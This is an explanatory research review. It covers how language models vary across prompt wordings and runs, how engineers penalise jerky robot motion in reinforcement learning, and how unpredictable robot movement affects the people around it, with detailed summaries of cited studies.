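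All 1,000 answers about Feynman began with the same 102 tokens. After "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, but the model now had two different texts to continue, and further near-ties between possible next tokens split the answers again. By the end of the 1,000-token answers, the most common version appeared only 78 times.

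An agent's early choices also determine what information it sees. Suppose the refund agent searches the airline's policy for "cancelled flights" on one run and "refunds" on the next. It may read different clauses and reach different decisions, each sensible given what it read. A later step can undo the difference, for example if both searches lead to the same clause. The Feynman test involved a single answer and no tools, so it doesn't show how often an agent's runs diverge, or converge again, over a task that takes hours.

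A test can also overstate a model's consistency if it keeps small differences from accumulating. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, discusses a common way of comparing two wordings of a question. The tester feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks what it would predict next at each point. This returns the model to the correct text after every token, so its predictions can look consistent even if it would write two different answers on its own.

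### Why wording matters

Rewording a request usually changes a model's scores much more than rounding does. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about which animal does not lay eggs. The model correctly chose dogs when the heading above the options was "Answers", but chose chickens when it was "ANSWERS".

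Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derive a limit on how much such a change can matter. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the model's representations of two wordings at some layer, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ the probabilities it then gives to a particular next token. The gradient *g* describes how quickly the logarithm of that probability changes as the representation moves away from *h*₀. For small movements, the change in log probability is roughly *g* multiplied by the movement, component by component, and added up. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) says that this total cannot exceed the product of the two lengths:

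|log *p*₁ − log *p*₀| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

For example, if the gradient has a length of 0.02 and the two representations are 70 apart, the token's log probability can change by up to 1.4, so its probability can rise or fall by a factor of up to about four. The probability might not change at all if the representation moves in a direction that doesn't affect it.

Liu and Chu measured the distance between two wordings of the same request, and the gradient, in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones. The gradient shrank, but not by enough to compensate, so the limit rose. An image classifier, by contrast, moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models don't group requests with the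 same meaning in this way and so have to learn each wording separately.

The limit explains less than this suggests, because a high limit allows a large change without causing one. The formula is also reliable only for small movements, and 70 may not be small. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's representations to a length of 1 before measuring distances, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without such scaling. The numbers in a language model's later layers tend to be larger anyway, which may account for some of the growth.

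Liu and Chu got better evidence by intervening directly. They ran a model on one wording, replaced its representation at a chosen layer with the one from another wording, and let the model continue. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the log probability of the right answer originally differed between wordings by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. The swap cut the difference to 1.66 when made a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 when made halfway through, and 0.73, a factor of about two, when made three-quarters of the way through. All 11 models showed the same pattern. This shows that the difference in representation helps cause the difference in answers. The swap is not a practical fix, however, because someone would have to know in advance which wording to copy from.

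Typing errors generally moved the representation furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then synonyms. This is probably because a typing error breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

In most of the models, the template (the standard text around a question) explained more of the variation in scores than the question did. Part of this effect may be a reasonable response to the template's wording rather than erratic behaviour. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" or ask for a single letter, while others do neither. A model that responds to the second kind by starting a full sentence will give the correct letter a low probability as its next token.

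### What makes a model less sensitive?

Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models by breaking down each model's score for the right answer into contributions from groups of words. For example, in "He is a green hand", "green" and "hand" together mean "beginner", which neither word means alone. The researchers then changed only the formatting around a question and measured how much each important contribution changed, relative to its average size. The result runs from 0, if nothing changes, to 2, if every contribution reverses. A doubled contribution scores 0.67.

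The models' average scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even in the steadiest model, changing capitals and punctuation typically had a larger effect than doubling a contribution. Most contributions were unstable even when the final answer stayed the same. These hidden changes don't matter on the outcome-only view, but they might on the warning-sign view. Models with higher scores also gave less consistent answers, which gives the warning-sign view some support.

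Four things went with lower sensitivity:

- **Fine-tuning.** Almost all the models that had received further training on instructions or conversations were less sensitive than the versions without it.
- **Scale.** Sensitivity fell as the number of parameters rose within a series, such as the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion.
- **Dense architecture.** A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a "mixture of experts" sends each token through only some of them. The mixtures were more sensitive, even compared with dense models that used a similar number of parameters at a time. A change of format may send the same question to different experts.
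- **Examples in the prompt.** Showing the model a worked example reduced sensitivity in every model tested. For most, the first example helped far more than the second or third.

All four mainly stabilised the contributions from small groups of words, which were already the most stable. Contributions that depended on many words at once remained unstable.

Older results are less encouraging about the effect of model size. Sadrieh cites a study of the Llama 2 chat models, from 2023, in which the standard deviation of performance across wordings rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's best and worst wordings were 45 percentage points apart. Both findings can be right because they are based on different measures. A weak model that fails under every wording has no accuracy to lose, so a stronger one can have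 a wider spread of results even if its internal calculations are steadier.

A large change to a prompt can also have no effect on a model's output. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, searched for text that they could delete from the examples in a prompt without changing the output. On average they removed 65 per cent of the characters. The two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, tolerated the most deletion. The test covered one narrow task, turning programming requests into logical formulas, and the search kept only deletions that left the output unchanged. Even so, the results suggest that the size of an edit does not reliably predict its effect.

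### Rewriting the request and taking a vote

Users can reduce variation without changing the model. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had one model produce ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions. A second model answered the originals and variants, 132,000 in all, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions that used specialist terms and stated exactly what to do got higher and steadier scores. For example, replacing "Check the inputs" with "Validate function parameters" leaves less room for interpretation. An automatic tool that rewrote requests this way cut the variation in scores on coding tasks by 40.7 per cent.

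Xie and colleagues call the link between high scores and steady scores a "scaling law", but the link is partly arithmetic, because scores close to the maximum of 100 have little room to vary. They also deliberately added ambiguity or irrelevant background to some variants, so a changed answer was not always a fault.

Another option is to ask the model several times, perhaps in several wordings, and take the majority answer. As Sadrieh points out, this multiplies the computation, and the sensitivity returns as soon as the voting stops. Voting works best for short answers that a program can compare, such as "approve" or "refuse", and is much harder to apply to long reports or sequences of actions. If the model makes the same mistake most of the time, the majority answer will also be wrong.

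### Training on many wordings

The simplest way to train a model to answer consistently is to show it the same question in many wordings, all with the same correct answer. Sadrieh tried this and several more elaborate methods on four models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The training data came from 48 datasets and the tests from 11 others that covered different kinds of task.

Sadrieh found that always using the wording that works best overall would leave much of the problem in place, because wordings that helped with some questions hurt with others. On average, 54 per cent of the gap between a question's best and worst wordings had nothing to do with some wordings being better overall.

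Training on all the wordings together has its own problem, because the adjustments for different wordings can partly cancel out. The training software works out how to adjust every parameter for each wording, then averages the adjustments. In the smallest Llama model, for 57 per cent of the parameters, at least two wordings produced opposite adjustments, and averaging all the adjustments cancelled out about a fifth of their total size.

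Sadrieh's remedy compares the total size of the positive and negative adjustments to each parameter, then averages only those on the larger side. Suppose four wordings produce adjustments of +3, +2, +2 and −1 to the same parameter. The plain average is +1.5. Because the positive adjustments outweigh the negative one, the new method ignores the −1 and averages the rest, which gives about +2.3. One version first discards the smallest 20 per cent of the adjustments for each wording, and another discards some at random.

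These methods nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary training on many wordings raised accuracy more but did not reliably reduce the variation. The methods need extra memory because the software must hold a separate set of adjustments for each wording. Sadrieh claims the improvement only for the two models in which training could adjust every parameter, which have 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the training adjusted only a small set of added parameters to save computing power. It is not yet known whether the method would work on a leading model, which would be hundreds of times larger.

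### Training for agreement

Consistency training directly teaches a model to respond to an altered request as it would have without the irrelevant change. One method in Sadrieh's comparison, PPCL, adds a penalty that grows with the difference between the model's probabilities for two wordings. Another, CoIN, changes the distance between representations that Liu and Chu measured. It moves the representations of two wordings of the same question closer together and those of different questions further apart.

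Neither PPCL nor CoIN worked well on new tasks. PPCL made the model consistent on the kinds of task it had trained on, but not on others. CoIN was meant to align the representations of the requests, but it mostly aligned those of the answers. This is one comparison on fairly small models, and Sadrieh chose the strength of PPCL's penalty after a short trial on only one of them, so a better-tuned version of PPCL might do more.

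Consistency training can also teach a model to ignore changes that matter, such as "Friday evening" in place of "Friday morning". CoIN offers some protection against this by pushing the model's internal representations of different questions apart.

A model can also learn a consistent mistake. PPCL's penalty is zero if the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer under every wording. PPCL also trains on correct answers, which discourages such mistakes. Some other methods use the model's own answers as the standard instead of an answer key. If the model's answer to the original wording is wrong, this training can spread the mistake to wordings it used to handle correctly.

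Sadrieh counts only questions that the model gets right under at least one wording, so that a model isn't rewarded for being consistently wrong. But if training makes the model always fail a question it had sometimes got right, that question drops out of the count. The model's steadiness score can then improve, and the loss would show up only in its accuracy.

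## Why do engineers penalise jerky robot motion when the task succeeds?

A robot that twitches while it works draws more power, heats its motors and wears out sooner. Twitching that does no damage in simulation can also make a real robot fail. Many engineers therefore train robots to move smoothly even when jerky motion would score just as well on the task. Nearly all their stated reasons are about damage, cost or failure, which fits the outcome-only view. But they can rarely list every such problem in advance, so they often penalise the jerky motion itself.

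### How training by reward produces jitter

Engineers train many robots with reinforcement learning. A policy, usually a neural network, turns what the robot senses into an action, such as a motor command. The training software runs the policy many times, usually in simulation, gives each run a score called the reward, and adjusts the policy to raise that score. If the reward measures only progress on the task, a jerky run scores as well as a smooth one that makes the same progress.

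*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) showed that jitter appears even in a very simple task. The policy has to move a point along a line to a target. Its input is the remaining distance and its action is the distance the point moves next, so the ideal action equals the remaining distance.

Suppose the point is at 0, the target is at 0.4, and an action can be anything from −1 to 1. The ideal policy moves the point by 0.4 and then leaves it there. A crude policy always moves it a full 1 toward the target, so the point jumps back and forth between 0 and 1 forever. The policies that Mysore and colleagues trained behaved more like the crude policy than the ideal one.

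The crude policy is also less accurate, missing the target by 0.5 on average, so jitter is not the best way to do this task. Mysore and colleagues suspect that policies learn to rush at the target early in training and then get stuck, because no small adjustment improves their score.

In other tasks, jitter does earn the highest reward. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, using a result from control theory. If a robot's motion responds in proportion to its commands, the benefit of an action *a* at any moment is *c* × *a*, where *c* depends on the situation. When *c* is 0.3, the best action is the largest one allowed, 1. When *c* falls to −0.01, the best action is −1. A tiny change in the situation can therefore flip the command from full power forwards to full power backwards, a pattern engineers call bang-bang control.

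The result changes if actions carry a penalty that rises with their square, as energy use often does. The best action then maximises *c* × *a* − *a*², so it is *c*/2. For the same two situations, that gives 0.15 and −0.005, so the command reverses only slightly.

Seyde and colleagues tested policies that could use only the two extreme commands. These policies did about as well as ordinary ones on most of the simulated tasks, which included walking and running. The ordinary policies could choose anything in between, but they often used the extremes too. The simulated robots' inertia probably smoothed out the jumps. On a real robot, the same switching would use more energy and require more maintenance, and the reward didn't include a penalty for either.

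### Penalising abrupt actions

Mysore and colleagues' remedy, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), adds two smoothness penalties to what the training maximises:

J − λ_T·L_T − λ_S·L_S

J is the expected reward. The temporal term, L_T, is the difference between the policy's actions at one moment and the next. The spatial term, L_S, is the difference between its actions in the present state and in a similar state, which the software creates by adding a little random noise to the robot's sensor readings. The engineer chooses the weights λ_T and λ_S, which set how much reward to give up for smoothness.

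In the example of the point on a line, the crude policy alternates between 1 and −1, so its temporal penalty is 2 at every step. The ideal policy's penalty is 0.4 once, when the point stops, and 0 after that. The spatial term separates them even more clearly. If the point is almost on target and sensor noise changes the measured distance from 0.01 to −0.01, the crude policy's action changes by 2, while the ideal policy's changes by 0.02.

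Dividing the change in action by the change in input gives 100 for the crude policy and 1 for the ideal one. A policy's Lipschitz constant is the largest such ratio it can produce, and a small constant guarantees that small changes in input cause only small changes in action. The ideal policy's constant is 1, but the crude policy has no finite constant because its action jumps by 2 when the input crosses zero, however small the change in input.

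Computing this constant exactly for a large neural network is impractical, so CAPS reduces differences in action at the states it samples during training. This lowers sensitivity on average but does not guarantee a limit everywhere. The spatial term targets input sensitivity, which *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) also identifies as the source of jitter on real robots.

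To compare policies, Mysore and colleagues needed a measure of smoothness. Any sequence of commands can be broken down into waves of different frequencies, and jitter shows up as strong fast waves. Their measure is

Sm = (2 / (*n* × *f*ₛ)) × Σ *M*ᵢ*f*ᵢ

where *M*ᵢ is the strength of the wave with frequency *f*ᵢ, *n* is the number of waves, and *f*ₛ is the number of commands per second. The fastest wave that the commands can represent has a frequency of *f*ₛ/2, so the formula multiplies each wave's strength by its frequency as a share of that maximum and takes the average. At 100 commands per second, a wave of 40 cycles per second counts 40 times as much as an equally strong wave of one cycle per second. A lower Sm means smoother commands, but scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

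### What smoothness saves and costs

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a quadrotor drone that had to turn at the rates a pilot asked for. They compared it with a conventional controller and with Neuroflight, an earlier neural network whose designers had put a lot of work into a reward for smooth flight. The table gives results from real flights, with Sm in thousandths.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Sm |
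|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both terms) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Compared with Neuroflight, CAPS cut power use by almost 80 per cent and Sm by 96 per cent. Neuroflight's commands could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable, and only a handful of the networks trained that way were fit to fly. The CAPS figures are averages over ten separately trained networks, all of which flew.

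The saving is smaller when CAPS is compared with the conventional controller, which used about a third of Neuroflight's current and was slightly more accurate than Neuroflight. CAPS used 40 per cent less current than the conventional controller but had nearly twice its tracking error, which Mysore and colleagues considered acceptable for flight. CAPS training also used a simpler reward than Neuroflight's, so the penalties may not account for the whole difference between CAPS and Neuroflight.

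CAPS made the commands smoother in all 16 combinations of four simulated tasks and four training methods, but its effect on reward varied. With the TD3 method on a task of swinging a pendulum upright, Sm fell from 43.9 to 5.92 thousandths, but the reward also fell, from −152.7 to −172.8, because the smoother policy took longer to get the pendulum upright. On a task with a four-legged walker, average reward rose with every method. With TD3 it rose from about 3,090 to 3,870, though results varied widely between training runs.

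Smoothing a trained policy's commands with a filter, as engineers do with conventional controllers, can make control worse. When Mysore and colleagues tried this on the point-on-a-line task, some filters caused slight overshooting, and one caused a complete loss of control. The network had trained on a system that responded to each command at once, so it overcorrected when the filter delayed the response.

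### Telling a turn from a zigzag

CAPS penalises every change of action, including useful ones. Suppose one car's steering angle goes 0, 5, 10, 15 degrees as it enters a bend, and another car's goes 0, 5, 0, 5 on a straight road. Both angles change by 5 degrees at each step, so the temporal penalty is the same.

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed Grad-CAPS, which penalises the difference between one change in action and the next. The car entering the bend adds 5 degrees each time, so its penalty is 0. The other car alternates between adding 5 and subtracting 5, so its penalty is 10. Grad-CAPS then divides this difference by the net change over the two steps, so that small zigzags count as much as large ones. Changes of +15 and −10 differ by 25 and add up to 5, so the penalty is 25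 / 5 = 5. Changes of +3 and −2 differ by 5 and add up to 1, so the penalty is also 5. A steady turn of +15 and then +10 has a penalty of only 5 / 25 = 0.2.

On a simulated running task, CAPS lowered the reward from about 13,060 to 10,130, while Grad-CAPS kept it at about 13,090. But Grad-CAPS reduced the average change between successive actions by only 10 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for CAPS. In simulated car racing, Grad-CAPS had both the highest reward and the smoothest steering. Lee and colleagues used the same penalty weight in all these comparisons, but their tests showed that CAPS followed a moving target better at lower weights, so an unsuitable weight may explain some of its losses.

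Engineers can also relax the penalty when the robot needs to change course. In *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (Cao, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the penalty weakens when the car is going slowly or earning little reward, which often means it is in a bend or about to leave the track. In simulation, the car completed 59 per cent of its runs with no penalty, 87 per cent with a fixed one and 95 per cent with the flexible one. On a real track, it completed 7, 9 and 11 out of 15 attempts, respectively.

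### Success in simulation, failure on the robot

Jitter matters most when a policy moves from simulation to a real machine. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to move a robot arm's hand to a target and hold it there for a second. In simulation, the best policy trained without a smoothness penalty always kept the hand within 10 centimetres of the target. On the real arm, the hand kept swinging back and forth, so it stayed within that distance for only 3 of 36 targets. The number rose to 18 for a policy trained with CAPS and 26 for one trained with a new method, CATS.

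The policy without a penalty already jittered in simulation, where its Sm was about 40 times that of the other two, but a tester who looked only at success rates at the 10-centimetre limit would have seen no difference between the three. This supports the view that jitter is a warning sign, although on the real arm it also directly caused the failures. In a second task, the arm only had to put down a cube, which gives jitter less chance to do damage than holding still does. The three policies succeeded in 4, 6 and 5 of 10 attempts, too few attempts to show a difference.

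CATS drops the spatial term from CAPS and keeps the temporal one. Ahn and colleagues prove that the temporal term partly replaces the spatial one. If two positions of the arm can both lead to the same next position, the temporal term brings the action in each closer to the action in that next position, and so brings the two actions closer to each other. On average, the squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the squared difference between successive actions. The proof doesn't show that all similar states share a next state, but in tests CATS was usually about as insensitive to sensor noise as methods with a spatial penalty.

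CATS also starts with no penalty and raises it steadily, so the policy learns the task before it learns to be smooth. Across five simulated tasks and two training methods, CATS cut Sm by 63 per cent on average without lowering the average reward in any combination of task and method. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS for these tests but took the settings for most rival methods from earlier work, which may have favoured CATS.

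Legged robots need smooth commands to keep their footing. According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), policies for walking and backflips that train without any such penalty tend to produce jittery motion and can make the feet chatter on the ground. *DAMP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, penalises how quickly the probability of an action changes as the sensed state changes:

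L = average of ‖∇ₛ log π(*a*|*s*)‖²

Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and the gradient ∇ₛ measures how fast the logarithm of that probability changes with *s*. The spatial term in CAPS has the same aim. Policies with this kind of Lipschitz constraint were less smooth than the alternatives in the walking and backflip tests, so the best method for legged robots is still unclear.

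*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) instead gives a legged robot with an arm a bonus for smoothness. For each joint, the bonus is proportional to exp(−|change in action| / σ), where the engineer chooses σ. The bonus is largest when the action stays the same and falls to 37 per cent of its maximum when the change equals σ. The stated reason is that oscillation could destabilise the robot or waste energy.

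### Robots that plan in chunks

The newest robot policies jitter for a different reason. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It is too slow to compute each movement separately, so it plans a chunk of them at once, and the robot carries out the first part before the model plans again.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a problem that can occur when a robot switches from one action chunk to the next. Suppose the first chunk takes the robot's hand over an obstacle. Before the hand gets there, the model generates a new chunk from fresh random noise, and this one goes under the obstacle. Either route would work, but switching between them makes the hand lurch. Averaging the two plans makes the movement gentler but could send the hand straight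 into the obstacle.

This jitter is run-to-run variation within a single movement, because the model chooses again several times during the same reach.

Black and colleagues' remedy, real-time chunking, commits the robot to the movements it will make while the model is still calculating, and has the model fill in the rest of the new chunk to fit them. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) builds a similar constraint into training. In *SEAM*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a correction that needs less computation and nudges each new chunk towards the unused part of the previous one. They compared the methods on ten simulated household tasks, with 130 attempts at each, and measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, from the differences between successive commands.

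| Method | Success | Jerk where chunks meet | Jerk within chunks | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 94.8% | 0.195 | 0.094 | 1.00 |
| Averaging overlapping plans | 82.7% | 0.031 | 0.031 | 1.00 |
| Real-time chunking | 95.1% | 0.090 | 0.075 | 1.22 |
| SEAM | 95.7% | 0.141 | 0.074 | 1.01 |

Averaging produced by far the smoothest motion but also the most failures. The other three success rates are too close to tell apart. The two corrections therefore reduced jerk considerably without clearly changing how often the robot succeeded, and the success rate alone would not show this effect.

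Other comparisons also find that policies with similar success rates can differ greatly in how jerkily they move. In *RoboEval* (2025), two policies packed a box in 54 and 48 per cent of attempts, a difference within the margin of error, but the average jerk was 27.6 metres per second cubed for one and 6.8 for the other.

Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, looked at how successful runs change when something irrelevant changes, such as the camera angle or lighting. With the camera moved, two models had similar success rates on one set of tasks, 69.7 and 68.0 per cent. Jerk in the first model's successful runs was typically 24 per cent higher than with the camera in its usual place, compared with 3 per cent higher for the second model.

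Across all the tests, changes that made a model fail more often also tended to make its successful runs jerkier, with a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match. This modestly supports the view that jerk is a warning sign. But on a set of longer tasks, the first model succeeded more often than the second under four kinds of change, even though its jerk rose more. Some of the extra jerk may come from recovering after a slip that would have made a less capable model fail. In one of the first model's successful runs in another test, for example, the robot dropped a bowl, picked it up again and finished the job.

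### What engineering practice shows

Engineers seem to object to jitter because of the harm it can do, not because they think it is bad in itself. Seyde and colleagues, for example, warn that bang-bang control, which uses only extreme actions, can damage real machines. But they also recommend it for some purposes, because extreme actions help a policy explore and find rewards that are hard to reach.

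Engineers also give up smoothness when it gets in the way of the task. Cao and colleagues relaxed their penalty in bends, and Zhan and colleagues treat averaging as a poor solution despite its very low jerk. These choices don't support the idea that engineers value smoothness for its own sake. They don't rule it out either, because someone who valued it slightly would make the same choices when smoothness interfered too much with the task.

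People watching a robot don't always prefer the smoothest run. In *Shades of Success*, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to rate simulated robot runs from 1 to 5. Among the 81 successful runs, high ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with low jerk, compared with 0.61 for a measure of how precisely the robot handled the objects. Smoother runs got better ratings when the task was to close a drawer, but jerkier runs did when it was to put a peg in a hole, because the raters cared about lining up the peg. There were only nine successful peg runs, and the raters worked from set criteria, so this is weak evidence about what people would prefer unprompted.

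The best argument against the outcome-only view is that engineers penalise jitter directly, instead of penalising its harmful effects and letting training find the best balance. One explanation is that they do not know all of those effects. Neuroflight tried to reward smooth flight in simulation, but the real drone still overheated. CAPS had no term for electrical current, yet current fell by almost 80 per cent.

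Adding a penalty for effort may not remove the jitter. If the reward penalises effort in proportion to its size, as with fuel, the best action *a* maximises *c* × *a* − |*a*|. That action is 0 when *c* is between −1 and 1, and full power when *c* is outside that range. The robot saves fuel but still switches abruptly between off and full power, so the reward would need a separate penalty for the wear this causes.

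Engineers who cared only about outcomes could also have good technical reasons to penalise jitter separately from the reward. The training software can calculate exactly how each adjustment to the network changes a smoothness penalty, but it has to estimate the effect on reward. Penalties inside the reward can also backfire. When Seyde and colleagues penalised large actions in tasks where rewards were rare, some policies learned to do almost nothing and never found the reward. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier work in which such penalties made oscillation worse.

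Speed limits similarly exist to prevent crashes. They apply even on an empty road, where speeding may hurt nobody, because lawmakers can't say in advance which fast journeys will end in a crash. Someone who holds the outcome-only view can likewise support penalising every twitch in training without believing that every twitch does harm. Engineering practice is good evidence that erratic behaviour deserves its own score, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is bad apart from its effects.

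Most of the engineers' reasons for penalising jerky motion concern power use and motor wear. Another is its effect on people. Higham and colleagues point out that unexpected movements can make users trust a robot less, even when it finishes the job.

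## What does unpredictable behaviour do to the people around it?

According to the burden view, erratic machines harm people even when nothing goes wrong, because people have to watch them, worry about them and plan around them. Laboratory research supports the claim about worry, finding that people are most tense when they can't tell whether something painful is about to happen. Many AI users complain about the time they spend checking its answers, though mainly because it makes mistakes rather than because it is inconsistent. The evidence about trust in robots is mixed, and someone who trusts an unreliable robot less may be right to do so. The clearest harm is physical, since self-driving cars have injured their own test drivers just by braking suddenly.

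### Expecting a movement and guessing its goal

Roboticists usually follow a distinction that Anca Dragan and two colleagues drew in 2013. A robot's motion is *predictable* if it matches what people expect when they already know the goal. It is *legible* if people who don't know the goal can work it out early from the motion.

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) explains how moving predictably can conflict with making the goal clear early when a robot arm reaches for one of two adjacent targets. Suppose the targets are two cups and the arm is going for the left one. Anyone who knows the goal will expect the straight route, because it is the shortest. But someone who doesn't know the goal can't tell which cup the arm will take until it is most of the way there. If the arm swings out to the left early on, the goal becomes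 obvious sooner, but the route is longer and looks odd to anyone who already knew the goal.

Dragan's formula for legibility is

L = ∫ P(*g* | motion up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here P is the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal *g* after watching the motion up to time *t*, and *f*(*t*) gives more weight to early moments. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, an observer looks at three moments, weighted 3, 2 and 1. On the straight route, their confidence in the left cup is 0.5, 0.6 and then 0.9, so the score is (1.5 + 1.2 + 0.9) / 6 = 0.6. On the curved route, their confidence is 0.8, 0.9 and then 1, so the score is about 0.87.

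Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose a matching formula for predictability:

M = (1/*N*) log *p*(motion | *g*, *s*)

*N* is the number of steps in the movement, and *p* is the probability that an observer who knows the goal *g* and the situation *s* would give to the whole movement. M is therefore an average over the steps. If the observer gives every step a probability of 0.5, M is −0.69. If one step in ten is instead a lurch that the observer gave a probability of 0.001, M falls to −1.31. If the lurch happens only once in 1,000 steps, M is −0.70, almost the same as with no lurch.

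A good average can hide the event that frightens people. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend reporting rare and extreme movements separately, because one unexplained lunge may matter more than many ordinary runs.

Jitter makes a robot less predictable, because even someone who knows its goal won't expect its hand to twitch on the way. Removing jitter solves only part of the problem, since an arm that moves smoothly and the same way every time can still leave the person next to it unsure which cup it is going for. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of an arm that helps a disabled person but doesn't show whether it will hand over a cup or put it down. A robot that hesitates is also hard to interpret, because it may be giving way, changing its plan or breaking down.

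Pagliarani and colleagues define safety as keeping the risk of physical injury within limits, and treat people's ability to anticipate what a robot will do as a separate requirement. They write that a safe and capable robot is still not trustworthy if people have to monitor it continuously. This is close to the burden view, but it is a proposed standard for designers, not an experimental finding.

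### Do people trust unpredictable robots less?

In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of predictability, legibility and explanation. They showed each of 322 people one of eight illustrated scenes in which a robot headed for its charging station. There was one scene for each combination of high and low levels of the three factors.

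The participants then rated how transparent the robot was, for example by saying how strongly they agreed that its behaviour was predictable. Predictability had a partial eta squared of 0.08, so it accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. If the groups were about the same size, that is a difference of roughly 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. Explanation had a larger effect (0.18) and legibility a smaller one (0.03).

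Predictability also affected trust in the robot's performance, meaning people's confidence that it was capable and reliable. People seem to have seen the unpredictable robot as less competent. Predictability had no significant effect on moral trust, which concerns qualities such as sincerity, or on anxiety. The scenes were a poor test of both, though, because a robot on its way to recharge has little opportunity to treat anyone badly, and a picture of one is unlikely to cause anxiety.

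A good explanation did more to make the robot seem predictable than predictable behaviour did (0.12 against 0.07). A developer might therefore make a robot seem more predictable by explaining it well, without changing how it moves. Nobody in the experiment had to guess the robot's next action, so the ratings measure how predictable it felt rather than how well people could predict it. In a second experiment, 901 people watched videos of a real robot, and those who saw the more transparent version rated it about two standard deviations higher for transparency. But this experiment changed predictability, legibility and explanation together, so the effect of predictability alone is unknown.

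Jerk is a more objective measure. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2025) used smoothness as a stand-in for predictability, on the grounds that very jerky movements can look erratic. In the experiment, a robot arm poured coarse salt into a beaker that a person held. The researchers told the 14 participants that the robot was mixing hazardous chemicals.

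Each person did the task 16 times. After every run but the first, they said whether they trusted the new movement more than their favourite so far. Between runs, an algorithm changed how long the movement took (5 to 10 seconds), how close the arm came to the person's body and how high it poured.

Less jerky movements did not consistently increase trust, although the researchers had expected them to. The researchers suggest that people may have preferred quick, direct movements to smoother ones that seemed slow or inefficient.

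This doesn't show that people are happy with a twitching robot, because the experiment never varied jerk separately from speed. If an arm follows the same path in half the time, its jerk is eight times as high at every point. The smoothness score adds up the square of the jerk over the whole movement. The squared jerk is 64 times as high but lasts half as long, so the total is 32 times as high. Anyone who preferred a faster arm was therefore likely to prefer a jerkier one.

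Campagna and colleagues also trained software to infer people's preferences from measurements of the person and the robot, and it was right 84 per cent of the time. That figure probably overstates its accuracy, because three-quarters of the examples before a final balancing step were synthetic and were given the labels of the nearest real ones. The most useful measurements were how quickly people reacted and how much attention they paid to the task. People generally preferred movements during which they watched the task less, which fits the idea that a trusted robot frees some of a person's attention, but at least one participant showed the opposite pattern.

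In *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving*, Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues (2020) varied only how a robot sped up and slowed down. In a University of Hertfordshire house used for robot research, 38 people aged 18 to 80 helped a wheeled robot clear away cups. The robot's speed rose and fell at a steady rate in two of the four rounds, and in the other two it started and stopped more gently, a technique borrowed from animated films. The researchers told participants the study was about how the robot handled the cups, so that nobody would concentrate on its motion.

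The gentler motion made no significant difference. Average ratings of perceived safety were 3.98 out of 5 with it and 3.93 without it, and people found the robot about equally likeable and intelligent either way.

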